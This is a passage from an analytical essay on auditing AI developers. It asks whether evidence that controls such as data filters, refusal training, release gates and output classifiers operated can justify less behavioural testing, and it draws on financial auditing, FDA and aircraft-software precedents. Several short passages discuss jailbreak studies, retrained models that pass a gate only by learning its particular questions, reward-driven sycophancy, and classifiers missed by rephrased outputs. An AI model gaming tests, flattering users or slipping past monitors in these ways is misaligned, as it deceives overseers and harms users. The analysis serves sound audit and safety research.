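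Later tests were less encouraging. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) describes reviews in which staff hid some of the usual software documents and compared the outcome with that of a normal review. Reviewers needed varying amounts of the hidden information to reach a comparable outcome. Documents connecting a product's intended use with its clinical evaluation and performance remained essential.

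The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) ended the pilot. Its stated reason was mainly legal:

- Only nine companies took part, because a federal paperwork law requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more.
- The agency could not require those companies to provide anything that existing law did not already demand. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.
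- Without a new law, the agency had to use an existing route for novel devices. Any special conditions it set for a pilot product would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. Few suitable devices came forward.

The agency concluded that the approach was impractical under its current powers and that a new system would need legislation.

The appraisals also had problems beyond the legal obstacles. The early ones had no criteria or indicators fixed in advance, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency collected 250 possible indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects and security, but it never turned them into a tested score. It also found that company appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It said it needed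 further work before it could identify any devices, even low-risk ones, for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

The FDA still thought that a robust appraisal could reduce the number of individual reviews and let the remaining ones concentrate on what an appraisal can't reveal. That may be right, but the pilot didn't produce enough evidence to settle it. The agency assumed that rigorous processes lead to safe software. It awarded no precertifications during the 2019 tests and did not compare the later safety records of companies with high and low scores. With nine volunteers, it would have had trouble separating the effect of good processes from the other advantages of good companies.

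A more recent dispute provides some of the missing evidence. Harrison.ai, which makes AI for radiology, wanted the FDA to exempt certain products from premarket review under conditions that relied partly on a manufacturer's earlier clearance. The agency refused in April 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency had examined several years of clearance applications for one type of image-analysis software. It had put every one on hold, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results, and in many cases the manufacturer already had authorization for a similar kind of product. Past success had therefore not reliably taught these companies how to test the next product, though a hold doesn't mean that the product was dangerous. The agency pointed out that a company may need different experts, data and methods when it moves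 from one diagnostic task to another.

For generative AI, the FDA is now considering an approach that resembles the licensing of doctors. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper that proposes benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The agency would evaluate the product as users encounter it, not just the underlying model. It acknowledged that such products may accept too many different inputs for the usual testing of a representative sample to be practical, so it has not found an easy alternative to process evidence.

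### What to assume about a developer with good processes

An AI auditor should probably start by giving no credit for controls (a control risk of 100%), and should not change that because of a certificate, a clean self-assessment or a good reputation. The state rules on toxic chemicals and the inspection weeks at hospitals suggest that the right process can improve results, but neither these nor the other cases show how much an auditor could reduce testing.

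To earn a discount, a developer would need evidence linking a specific control to the result in question. In the medication-dose case, an ISO certificate would not provide that evidence, but comparing failure rates with and without the refusal training might, if the developer tested the kinds of requests users actually send.

Evidence of a bad process deserves more weight than evidence of a good one. If the developer cannot say which version of the model passed its internal tests, the auditor has good reason to test more, but excellent records alone would not justify testing less.

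## Controls that shape behavior and controls that govern procedure

To link a control to a model's answers, a developer has to show how the control could affect them. Some controls affect the answers directly. Removing documents from the training data, for example, changes the text the model learns from and may change how it answers. Other controls work only through people. Keeping committee minutes, for example, affects the answers only if someone reads the minutes and acts on them.

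Behavior-shaping controls, such as data filtering and safety training, change what the model learns or what the running system can output. Procedural controls, such as approvals, documentation and change logs, govern people and records. To classify a control, an auditor can imagine that the developer skipped it but everyone at the company still made the same decisions. If the released system might then answer some requests differently, the control shapes behavior. If skipping the control could change the system's answers only by changing someone's decisions, the control is procedural.

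### Three routes from a control to behavior

A control can affect what users see in three ways. It can change the model or the software around it, as a data filter does. It can determine whether a model reaches users, as a release gate does. Or it can record what happened and assign responsibility, as a change log does. Gates and records are both procedural, but a gate can do much more to protect users.

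Suppose that 30 of every 100 models a developer trains exceed its error limit. A test suite fails 24 of those 30 and passes the other 6, along with all 70 models within the limit. If the developer releases only the models that pass, 6 of the 76 released models exceed the limit, or about 8% instead of 30%. This release rule lowers the share without changing any model. In practice, the developer will usually retrain a model that fails, so the test result also influences behavior through the new training.

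A record has no such effect by itself, but an auditor may be unable to check anything else without it. If the change logs are unreliable, nobody can confirm which refusal examples the developer used. Accountants recognize a similar kind of control that supports other controls. *Proposed ISA 315 (Revised), Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (Bahlmann and Minnaar, 2019), a draft international auditing standard, defines general IT controls as those that keep a company's computer systems working properly, including the other controls that run on them.

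### Where the distinction appears in other work

The closest match to this distinction is in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) from Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behavior. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues start from a system's effects on the world and work backwards through the causes. The system's behavior depends on its abilities, its inclinations and what it has access to, such as the internet. Its abilities and inclinations depend on the internal structure it developed in training, which depends on the training data and the amount of computing power used. Further back are the developer's decisions about training, security and deployment, and then the company's governance and the rules it works under.

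Sharkey and colleagues match five kinds of audit to parts of this chain: evaluations of the system, and audits of security, deployment, training design and governance. Their chain helps explain why the difference between behavior-shaping and procedural controls matters, though they don't draw that distinction themselves. A data filter acts a few steps away from the behavior, while a committee's charter acts at the far end of the chain. The charter can only make good decisions more likely, and its effect can be lost at any step in between.

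*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) separates audits of an AI system from audits of the provider's internal controls. It divides those controls into company-wide ones, such as guidelines on using AI and staff education, and ones for a particular system, such as preparing its test plan and approving the results before release. The first group roughly serves to prepare people, and the second to inform a release decision. Data filtering doesn't fit neatly into either kind of audit, because the paper treats training data as part of the system, while the rules for filtering it are also an internal control.

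Gomez and colleagues sort audits into model, system and governance levels. They put refusals and output filters at the model level and release gates at the governance level, which matches the distinction here between shaping behavior and governing procedure. But their system level includes both limits on who can use a model, which restrict what it can do, and logs, which only record what it did.

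The best-known lists of AI controls mix the two types. According to an unofficial guide from RiskProfs, the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex of 38 controls in nine areas. Controls that shape behavior would mostly fall in two of these areas, the system's life cycle (nine controls) and its data (five). The other 24 controls cover matters such as policies, internal roles, resources and suppliers. The life-cycle area also includes some procedural controls, such as those on technical documentation and event logs.

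NIST, the US standards agency, has matched the final draft of that standard to its own AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's list includes training for staff, documentation of test methods and a decision on whether deployment should proceed. It also includes a requirement about results, which is that the developer must demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. A developer could put most of the other controls in place without changing any of its model's answers.

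A related debate is about whether governments should regulate AI companies or their models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for rules that apply to the companies and focus largely on their procedures. But a rule for companies could require either type of control, since a government could order a developer to filter its data or to keep minutes.

### Preventive and detective controls

Financial auditors use an older pair of terms, preventive and detective controls. In the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal controls, a preventive control aims to stop an error or fraud from occurring, and a detective control aims to find one that has already occurred. A McGraw Hill auditing glossary adds corrective controls, which fix problems that detective controls have found.

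Accountants are now applying these terms to AI. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) adapts a widely used internal-control framework written by a committee of accounting and finance associations. According to Becker, a training company, the guidance has firms design preventive, detective and corrective controls.

Labels such as "preventive" and "detective" describe when a control acts relative to an error, so they can't replace the distinction between shaping behavior and governing procedure. Staff training and data filtering are both preventive, but only filtering changes what the model learns. The label can also depend on what counts as the error. An output classifier, a program that checks each answer before the user sees it, is detective if the error is the model writing a bad answer and preventive if the error is the user receiving one.

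The PCAOB tells auditors to choose which controls to test by how well the controls address the risk, regardless of their labels. It also distinguishes company-wide controls by their precision, an idea that is more useful for AI. Some, such as management's attitude to honest reporting, have an important but indirect effect on errors. Others monitor lower-level controls and may reveal when those fail, but are too imprecise to address a particular risk on their own. A few are precise enough to prevent or detect the error themselves, and auditors who find one need not test other controls for that risk.

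For the dose claim, a precise control would have to distinguish an assistant that gives individual doses in 0.5% of requests from one that gives them in 3%. A safety committee that sees only a summary of the evidence can't make that distinction, however conscientious its members are.

### Ten common controls

A test of controls can show that a control operated as designed. The last column of the table lists what an auditor would still not know after testing each control and finding no deviations.

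| Control | Route to behavior | "Operated as designed" means | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Changes what the model learns | The filter removed every document that matched its rules | Whether the rules matched the right documents, and whether the model learned the same thing elsewhere |
| Refusal training | Changes what the model learns | The developer trained the model on the approved examples and rewards | How often the model refuses requests unlike the examples |
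| Written behavior specification | Changes what the model learns, if training used it | Graders scored answers against the current text, and the scores went into training | Whether the graders understood the text as intended, and whether the model follows it |
| Output classifier | Changes what the system can output | The classifier checked every answer and blocked those that scored above the threshold | How many bad answers score below the threshold |
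| Prompt change review | Decides whether new instructions go live | A reviewer approved each change in advance | How the new wording affects answers on other subjects |
| Test suite | Informs the release decision | Staff ran every test on the release version and recorded the true scores | The failure rate on requests that the suite leaves out |
| Release sign-off | Decides whether a model reaches users | The right people saw the required evidence and approved the release | Whether the evidence was sound, and whether they would have stopped a bad model |
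| Documentation | Records | The documents are complete, accurate and current | Whether the system they describe behaves well |
| Incident reporting | Records, and may prompt a later fix | Staff logged and reported every incident they knew about | How many incidents nobody noticed |
| Staff training | Prepares people for their duties | Staff completed the course and passed | Whether they worked differently afterwards, and whether that changed the model |

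Incident reporting may be a legal duty as well as a company policy. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. A developer can meet that duty without changing the model. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors check whether incidents led to responses such as model updates.

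### A filter that runs perfectly

A data filtering control can run without error and still miss its objective, which the PCAOB calls a deficiency in design.

The developer in the medication-dose case wants to remove documents that match patients' details to doses. If its filter looks for a medicine's name near a patient's age or weight, it will miss a forum post that uses a nickname for the medicine. It may also delete an article in which a pharmacist explains why nobody should recommend a dose without seeing the patient's records, even though the developer wants the model to learn that attitude. Neither mistake would appear in the logs, because the filter would have run as designed.

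Better rules would solve only part of the problem. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that filtering can give strong guarantees, because models generalize. A model might work out how to make a dangerous chemical from what it knows about similar, safe ones. It could work out a dose more easily. If a leaflet in the training data gives 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a user's child weighs 20 kilograms, the model only has to multiply to get 200 milligrams. Filtering can still help because, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, figuring something out is harder than being taught it.

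A model can also learn after training. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a system may gain new abilities from documents in its instructions or in a database it searches. If a user pastes in a dosing chart, filtering the training data won't stop the model from using it.

A walkthrough is usually enough to judge the design of a financial control. A walkthrough of a data filter, however, would show the filter's rules but not their effect on the model's answers. The developer would need to compare models trained with and without the filter to measure that effect.

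### Specifications, prompts and sign-offs

Many developers write a specification of how their models should behave. Whether the specification shapes behavior depends on how the developer uses it. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and those judgments become rewards in reinforcement learning. Sharkey and colleagues list Constitutional AI among the fine-tuning methods that drastically change what systems can do and tend to do.

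If a developer publishes a similar text but never uses it in training, the text is only documentation, though it may still give an auditor criteria for judging the system. The developer might also put the text in the system prompt, where it would influence answers without any training. To find out which of these happened, an auditor would have to trace the specification into the graders' instructions, their scores and the training runs. The auditor may find a conflict. If the specification forbids individual doses but the graders' instructions reward specific answers, the model will learn from the rewards.

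System prompts need the opposite treatment from unused specifications, because even a short edit can change behavior at once. Sharkey and colleagues think that changing a released system's prompt could alter its abilities enough to justify a new audit. Reviewing the change is a procedural control, although the prompt itself shapes behavior. A reviewer might approve the sentence "Give direct, specific answers" because users had complained about vagueness, and the new sentence might lead the assistant to give more doses.

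A release sign-off is also procedural, but it can protect users completely from a model that the signers reject. Its value depends on what the signers know and whether they are willing to say no. On the signers' knowledge, Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit bureau that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. The company had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but attackers exploited known weaknesses that it had not patched. To judge whether signers are willing to say no, Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for occasions when the developer's safety framework stopped or substantially changed a release.

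The sign-off must also apply to the model that is released. Gomez and colleagues propose a cryptographic check that the version the developer tested is identical to the one it released. The check is purely procedural, but without it the test results might describe a different model. Even a well-run sign-off process covers only the models submitted to it, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching outside users, for instance while the developer's own staff are using it.

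### Output classifiers

Of the ten controls, an output classifier is most like the clerk who matches invoices to orders. It checks every answer before it reaches anyone and leaves a record each time. An auditor can sample those records from the whole period to confirm that the classifier was running.

The PCAOB also allows "benchmarking" of fully automated controls, in which an auditor who tested a control in an earlier year may conclude that it still works without repeating the test. The company's controls over software access and changes must be effective, and the auditor must verify that the control itself has not changed. An AI auditor might hope to measure a classifier's miss rate once and then check only that the developer is still running the same version.

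But the PCAOB warns that an automated control may depend on things outside its own program. A program that calculates interest needs a correct table of rates. A check that assumes every amount is positive stops working when negative amounts enter the account. A dose classifier might similarly depend on a list of medicines that goes out of date. More seriously, if the developer retrained the model and it began writing "two of the small white ones" instead of "10 milligrams", the classifier could miss many more doses even though its own code hadn't changed. The auditor should therefore measure the miss rate again whenever the model changes.

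Accounting software that compares an invoice with an order applies a fixed rule, and the auditor can apply the same rule to check the result. Most modern classifiers instead learned their task from examples, so they make mistakes even when they run exactly as designed. An auditor who reruns a classifier on the same answer should get the same score, which confirms that the classifier ran but not that the score was right. Gomez and colleagues note that both classifiers and refusals let through a measurable share of harmful requests.

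### The controls in the medication-dose case

The developer's claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 ordinary requests covers what the assistant tends to do, not what it could do if someone tried hard enough. Sharkey and colleagues make this distinction with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that usually refused harmful requests but could fulfill them when users tricked it.

Of the developer's four controls, refusal training bears most directly on the claim because it changes the assistant's tendency to refuse. The data filter mainly affects what the assistant knows, so even if the filter failed badly, the claim would still be true as long as the assistant reliably refused. An auditor with limited time should spend more of it on the refusal examples and the graders' instructions than on the filter's logs.

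The test suite and the safety committee together determine which models are released. If the committee has approved all 12 releases it has reviewed, the auditor can't easily tell whether the models were good or the committee approves everything. One documented refusal, followed by retraining and a better score, would be more persuasive than years of orderly meeting minutes. But it would show only that the committee acts on the suite's results, and the suite may not resemble what users ask.

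None of the four controls checks individual answers, so the developer might add an output classifier. If the assistant gives an individual dose in response to 4% of relevant requests and the classifier misses a fifth of those answers, users receive a dose in 0.8% of relevant requests and the claim is true. If the classifier misses two fifths, the rate is 1.6% and the claim is false. The logs would look equally good in both cases. To find the miss rate, the auditor would have to read a sample of the answers that the classifier let through and count the doses in them, which is already behavioral testing.

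## The argument that learned behavior cannot be audited through controls

An auditor who measures a classifier's miss rate by reading the answers it let through is already testing behavior. Some writers on auditing would say that the same is true of controls on learned behavior generally, because evidence that a control operated is a poor guide to what the model learned. The full argument has four steps:

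1. Auditors may rely on a control, and test less, only if the control acts on the thing they are reporting on.
2. A model's behavior comes from optimization on data (the repeated adjustment of its weights during training), not from approvals and reviews.
3. Evidence that the developer's controls operated is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's behavior meets the criterion.
4. Such evidence therefore cannot justify less behavioral testing.

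### Who holds the premises

Different writers hold different parts of this argument. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) come close to the first premise in *Beyond the Checkbox*, a study of early audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires the largest platforms to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors used methods inherited from financial auditing. Solarova and colleagues argue that these methods suit systems such as ledgers, where documented procedures reliably predict what happens, but not recommender systems, which keep changing as they learn from new data. At Facebook and Instagram, the auditors confirmed that users could easily find and change their recommendation settings, but this doesn't show how much changing the settings affects a user's feed.

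AI developers themselves supply the second premise. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its models' behaviors were "not programmed explicitly" and compared the process to training a dog. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), who runs Anthropic, compared it instead to growing a plant and wrote that a developer can choose the water, the sunlight and the trellis but can't predict the plant's exact shape.

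Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider what an auditor could learn from a developer's training data, its training procedure, its model's untrained architecture, or the finished model. The same data can produce many different models, depending on how the developer trains on it. So can the same procedure, partly because training may start from different weights. Only the finished model avoids this problem, so Cen and Alur conclude that auditors must at least be able to send it queries. Engineers made a similar argument about conventional software much earlier. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes a "large inductive gap" between following a good development process and achieving a low failure rate.

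The last premise has the least support. Cen and Alur insist on access to the model but don't say whether good records could reduce the number of queries needed. *From Process to Evidence* objects to replacing measurement with process, but not to measuring less.

### Indirect controls in finance

Requiring auditors to rely only on controls that act directly on what they report on would make some ordinary financial auditing improper. The PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate a company's "control environment", which includes the integrity of its top managers and the board's oversight of financial reporting, neither of which acts directly on an invoice. In 2023 the chief accountant of the SEC, the US securities regulator, criticized auditors who focus too narrowly on risks that directly affect financial reporting. One example of what they might overlook was a data breach in a system outside the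 company's financial controls.

However, the PCAOB gives the most indirect controls a limited role. They may affect which other controls an auditor tests, and how thoroughly. An honest and attentive board might persuade an auditor to examine fewer of the clerk's invoice checks, but the auditor would still be relying on the clerk to check the invoices. Pervasive weaknesses in the control environment have a more direct effect, because auditors who find them may need more persuasive evidence from the accounts themselves.

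The first premise therefore needs a small correction. Relying on controls requires at least one that acts directly on the thing reported on and is precise enough to stop a material failure. Indirect controls can support that control. An AI developer with an excellent safety culture but no such control would not qualify for any reduction in testing.

### Controls that act on training

The second premise is a false choice between optimization and approvals, because people choose the data and what the optimization rewards. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times as much weight as a "like". The company's data scientists found only in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Someone had chosen that weight, and the choice changed what users saw. An auditor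 who read the objective earlier could have asked the company to justify it.

Data filters and refusal training also act on what a model learns. A defender of the argument can accept this and say that controls set the conditions for training but do not determine the result. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) supports that version. The Model Spec is the company's approved description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI calls it a target. It gives four reasons why its released models don't fully match the text:

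- Training can lag behind changes to the text.
- Training can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts it.
- No training covers every situation.
- A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

An auditor could discover a lag by comparing dates, and might discover some of the accidental lessons by reading the graders' instructions. The other two problems would usually leave no trace in the records. In the Facebook case, too, an auditor might have guessed that the extra weight would promote emotional posts, but not the size of the effect, which a claim about a failure rate depends on.

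### Two developers with identical records

Suppose two developers use the same data filter and refusal examples, their safety committees keep equally good minutes, and their models get the same score on the same test suite. But the models started training from different random weights, and in ordinary use one gives an individual dose in 0.5% of relevant requests and the other in 3%. An auditor who reads only the records must reach the same conclusion about both developers, and will be wrong about one of them.

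This shows that records don't determine behavior, but that isn't enough to establish the third premise. Two companies could also have identical signed invoices and different accounts because one of them never entered some of its bills, yet auditors still rely on the signatures, within limits. The value of records as evidence depends on how often models with the same records differ this much, which only experiments can settle. Good records would be an excellent guide to behavior if it happened to one pair of developers in a hundred, but a poor one if it happened to one pair in three.

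### A gate that changes no model

A release gate is a clearer counterexample to the third premise because it can lower the risk to users without changing any model. If 20% of candidate models fail the criterion, and the gate stops 80% of those while passing all the others, it stops 16 of every 100 candidates and releases 84, of which 4 (about 4.8%) fail.

In general:

Share of released models that fail = (b × m) / (b × m + 1 − b)

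Here b is the share of candidates that are bad, and m is the share of bad candidates that the gate misses. This is Leslie's conditional formula for audit risk before the auditor has run any tests, with b as the inherent risk and m as the control risk.

The defender's best answer is that logs don't tell the auditor m, the share of bad models that the gate misses. Logs can show that the gate ran before every release and that nobody overrode it, but they would look the same if the gate missed 60% of bad models instead of 20%. At 60%, 12 of every 92 released models, or 13%, would fail. To estimate m, someone has to find bad models that passed the gate, which means testing their behavior in a way that the gate does not.

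The gate also works because it includes behavioral tests. A committee that approved or rejected models without any information about their behavior would probably stop good and bad ones at the same rate, and 20% of the released models would still fail.

The failure rate also depends on what happens to the 16 rejected models. Suppose the developer retrains each one until it passes, but half of them pass only because they have learned to handle the gate's particular questions. The developer then releases all 100 models, and 12 of them are bad: the 4 that the gate missed the first time and 8 of the retrained ones. The logs still correctly show that every model passed before release.

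### Careful developers

Process evidence can be informative even when the process has no effect on the model. It is *causal* if carrying out the process changes the behavior that reaches users, as a good release gate does, and *merely informative* if the process and the behavior only share a cause. For example, complete change logs don't make an assistant refuse to give doses, but staff who are careful about logs may also be careful about refusal examples.

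To see how much this could help an auditor, suppose there are 200 developers, half of them careful and half careless. Models from 10% of the careful developers and 40% of the careless ones fail the criterion, so the overall failure rate is 25%. Ninety of the careful developers and 30 of the careless ones have complete logs. If logs are related to quality only through the developer's carefulness, 21 of the 120 developers with complete logs have a failing model (17.5%), compared with 29 of the 80 without (36%).

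So the third premise is too strong if it means that only causal evidence counts. But merely informative evidence, like a certificate, loses its value once careless developers adopt the process to get credit for it. If every developer kept complete logs, their failure rate would be 25% again. A gate that stops bad models would still stop them after auditors began to give credit for it, as long as developers didn't weaken it or train their models to pass it.

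McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, defends process standards for safety-critical software on partly similar grounds. McDermid thinks it is infeasible to demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents, but argues that a good standard reduces uncertainty about a project more than a poor one does. The evidence may not support a stronger claim. Habli and colleagues quote an earlier paper by McDermid, which found that the evidence did not support the assumption that more demanding processes produced software with lower failure rates.

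### The case of aircraft software

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) make a more exact case for process evidence in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. Much of the assurance work on aircraft software consists of examining requirements, specifications and code without running the program. Nobody expects this work to find faults, and if it did, certifiers would seriously doubt the development process. Rushby and colleagues propose that this work is valuable because it increases confidence that the software has no serious faults.

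Let p be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and let f be the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The chance of completing n flights without a failure is:

p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)^n

Only the second term shrinks as the number of flights grows. If assurance work justifies setting p at 0.99, the chance of never having a failure stays at 99% or more for any number of flights. Test flights could not establish this. Rushby and colleagues assume about 1,000 before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights. Habli and colleagues cite an estimate that establishing a failure rate below one in a billion hours would take 114,155 years of testing.

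Aircraft certifiers therefore depend on process evidence because testing cannot verify their target and because perfect software is a realistic possibility. Neither reason applies in the medication-dose case. An auditor can test a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 requests with a manageable number of requests, and the developer claims only that failures are rare. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on autonomous vehicles, likewise allows for failures in its statistics because AI systems do fail in operation. If p is zero, only (1 − f)^n remains, and the auditor needs to know f, which a behavioral test measures.

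Rushby's 2006 talk *Scientific Certification* was harsher about software standards, summing up their logic as "we'll show how hard we've tried" because we can't show how well we've done. Offering evidence of effort instead of results is harder to justify when an auditor can measure the results.

### Bad process with a good model, and the reverse

A developer could lose its change logs and never convene its safety committee, and its assistant could still give an individual dose in only 0.2% of relevant requests. An auditor could confirm that rate by testing the assistant heavily, without relying on the developer's controls. The PCAOB accepts the equivalent in finance, where a company can have a material weakness in its controls even though its accounts are not materially wrong.

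The chaos would still limit what the auditor could conclude, because without reliable records of versions, nobody could tell whether next week's assistant was the one the auditor tested. The tests would also support only the dose claim. Brundage and colleagues argue that isolated tests of models and systems cannot support every safety and security claim, because some risks arise from how the company is run. For instance, testing an assistant's answers would not reveal how easily someone could steal the model.

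In the opposite case, the developer follows its process perfectly but trains the model toward the wrong goal. A developer rewards its model for answers that users rate highly. It records every rating accurately, reviews every change to the training code, and releases a model only if its ratings have improved. Users like to get a specific dose, so the model learns to give one. The dose claim is then false even though every control operated as designed.

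OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025. According to *SpecEval* (2025), the company's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, but an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Auditors can also check the wrong thing. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from showing a user ads based on profiling when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. According to Solarova and colleagues, Meta's auditors judged who was a minor by the age users had stated. Even a perfect check of stated ages would miss children who had claimed to be adults.

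Sometimes an auditor could detect a wrong target from the process evidence alone. An auditor who compared the reward with the dose policy would see the conflict before sending any requests. But finding the conflict would be a reason to test more, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to reduce testing.

### From weak evidence to less testing

Even if process evidence is weak, it might justify a control risk slightly below 100%, and so a small reduction in testing. But the PCAOB requires evidence for any figure below 100%, and an auditor who has seen only logs and minutes would struggle to defend 90%, let alone 50%.

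Researchers who assess autonomous vehicles can use partial evidence through conservative Bayesian inference. They state only the prior beliefs they can justify, then combine the least favorable assumptions consistent with those beliefs with the vehicle's operating record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions that use safe operation before a software change to support claims about the changed version, given some reason to believe the change was an improvement. An AI auditor could likewise treat process evidence as a prior belief, but would still need to justify the probability assigned to it.

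*From Process to Evidence* reports that the American Bar Association lets lawyers check an AI tool's output less thoroughly when prior testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it. This allowance is based on how the tool performed rather than how its maker was organized.

Process evidence can also change which tests an auditor runs. After learning that the developer used users' ratings as rewards, an auditor could write requests in which a worried parent begs for a number. These might reveal more about the system than a thousand requests like the ones in the refusal training. The PCAOB likewise warns that, in auditing accounts, a larger test doesn't address a risk unless the evidence is relevant and reliable. Better-chosen requests are useful, but the fourth premise is about the amount of testing, and adding them would not by itself make the representative sample smaller.

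The argument also works only if behavioral tests can settle the claim being audited. They can settle the dose claim, but not claims about hidden objectives. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a finite set of tests also cannot prove that a model behaves well in every situation, although a single counterexample can refute that claim. For both kinds of claim, an auditor may need evidence beyond tests, however weak the process evidence is.

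Despite these objections, a weaker conclusion holds. Evidence that controls operated as designed does not, on its own, justify fewer tests of a learned behavior. A developer could support testing less by showing how much a control lowers the failure rate, or what share of bad models a gate stops, but someone would first have to measure that effect by testing behavior.

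## What experiments show about training controls and learned behavior

Researchers can train the same model several times to find out how often identical records lead to different behavior. They can also compare models trained with and without a control, such as a data filter, to measure the control's effect.

### Training the same model more than once

This problem is usually called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Held-out data are examples of the same kind as the training data, which the developer sets aside for testing. They studied systems that recognize images, read medical scans, process language and make predictions from health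 records. They changed only details that should not matter, such as the random seed, a number that can determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The retrained models matched on held-out data but diverged on "stress tests", which used altered inputs or covered particular groups of people. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of this in every application.

Underspecification differs from a fault in the data that causes every model to make the same kind of error. In one such case, a program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. An auditor who looked through the training images might have noticed the ink. With underspecification, the data may contain no such clue.

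Newer experiments have found the same pattern in speech and language models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of one speech-recognition model. All six started from the same weights, so the random seed could change only the order of the data and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in the training data, but by as much as 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. A pre-release test that used only the first kind of recording would have missed the larger difference.

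When training is repeated, some of a model's behaviors can vary much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three training runs that taught a model to reason in Greek and differed only in the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek every time and at about the same length, but the share of responses that omitted the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. An auditor who checked only the language would have concluded that the training was very reliable.

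The study closest to the medication-dose case, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), measured refusals. The researchers trained three base models on each of 25 pretraining datasets, using different seeds. They made two safety-trained versions of each base model, changing only the order of the safety training examples, which produced 150 models with a billion weights each. They tested each model on about 3,200 harmful requests worded to get around a refusal, sending each request 20 times.

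The models differed in how often they failed to refuse. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. An auditor who knew exactly which dataset a developer had used could therefore predict the failure rate only somewhat better, because the remaining 51% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation about 71% as large as the original. The dataset's share is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%. Every model had the same safety examples, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an auditor could learn by comparing good safety training with bad.

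Chang and colleagues also looked at which requests each model failed on. The weak points of two models built from the same base model had a correlation of 0.98. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81, not much higher than the 0.78 for models trained on different data. The wording that most often defeated one model was still the most effective in 67% of cases when safety training was repeated on the same base model, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Earlier test results would therefore better predict where a new model fails if the developer kept the same base model than if it faithfully repeated the whole process.

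Even with perfect records, including the random seed, a developer might be unable to recreate its own model. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the correlation between models from runs sharing that seed was only 0.84. Tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out arithmetic can make such runs diverge.

These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the requests were attacks instead of everyday questions. The automatic judge also labeled too many answers as failures. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 53%, which Chang and colleagues corrected to about 28% after checking the labels. The dose claim is about ordinary requests, where the variation could be larger or smaller.

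Some other results are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights and found that training was generally very consistent, apart from some outliers. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested grammar in models trained from three seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst of the three was 0.02, although in a tenth of cases it was 0.16 or more. Learning grammar probably depends less on chance than learning to refuse requests on an unusual subject, because most sentences in the training data contain some grammar to learn from.

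Two findings by Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, fit this explanation. Models trained from different seeds agreed sooner and more reliably about frequent words than about rare ones. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones never did. Commercial models are larger than the ones Chang and colleagues studied, so they may vary less, but the experiment would be expensive to repeat at that scale. Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained ten models of 7 billion weights, each taking about 15,000 hours of computing time on a single chip.

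### Filtering out knowledge

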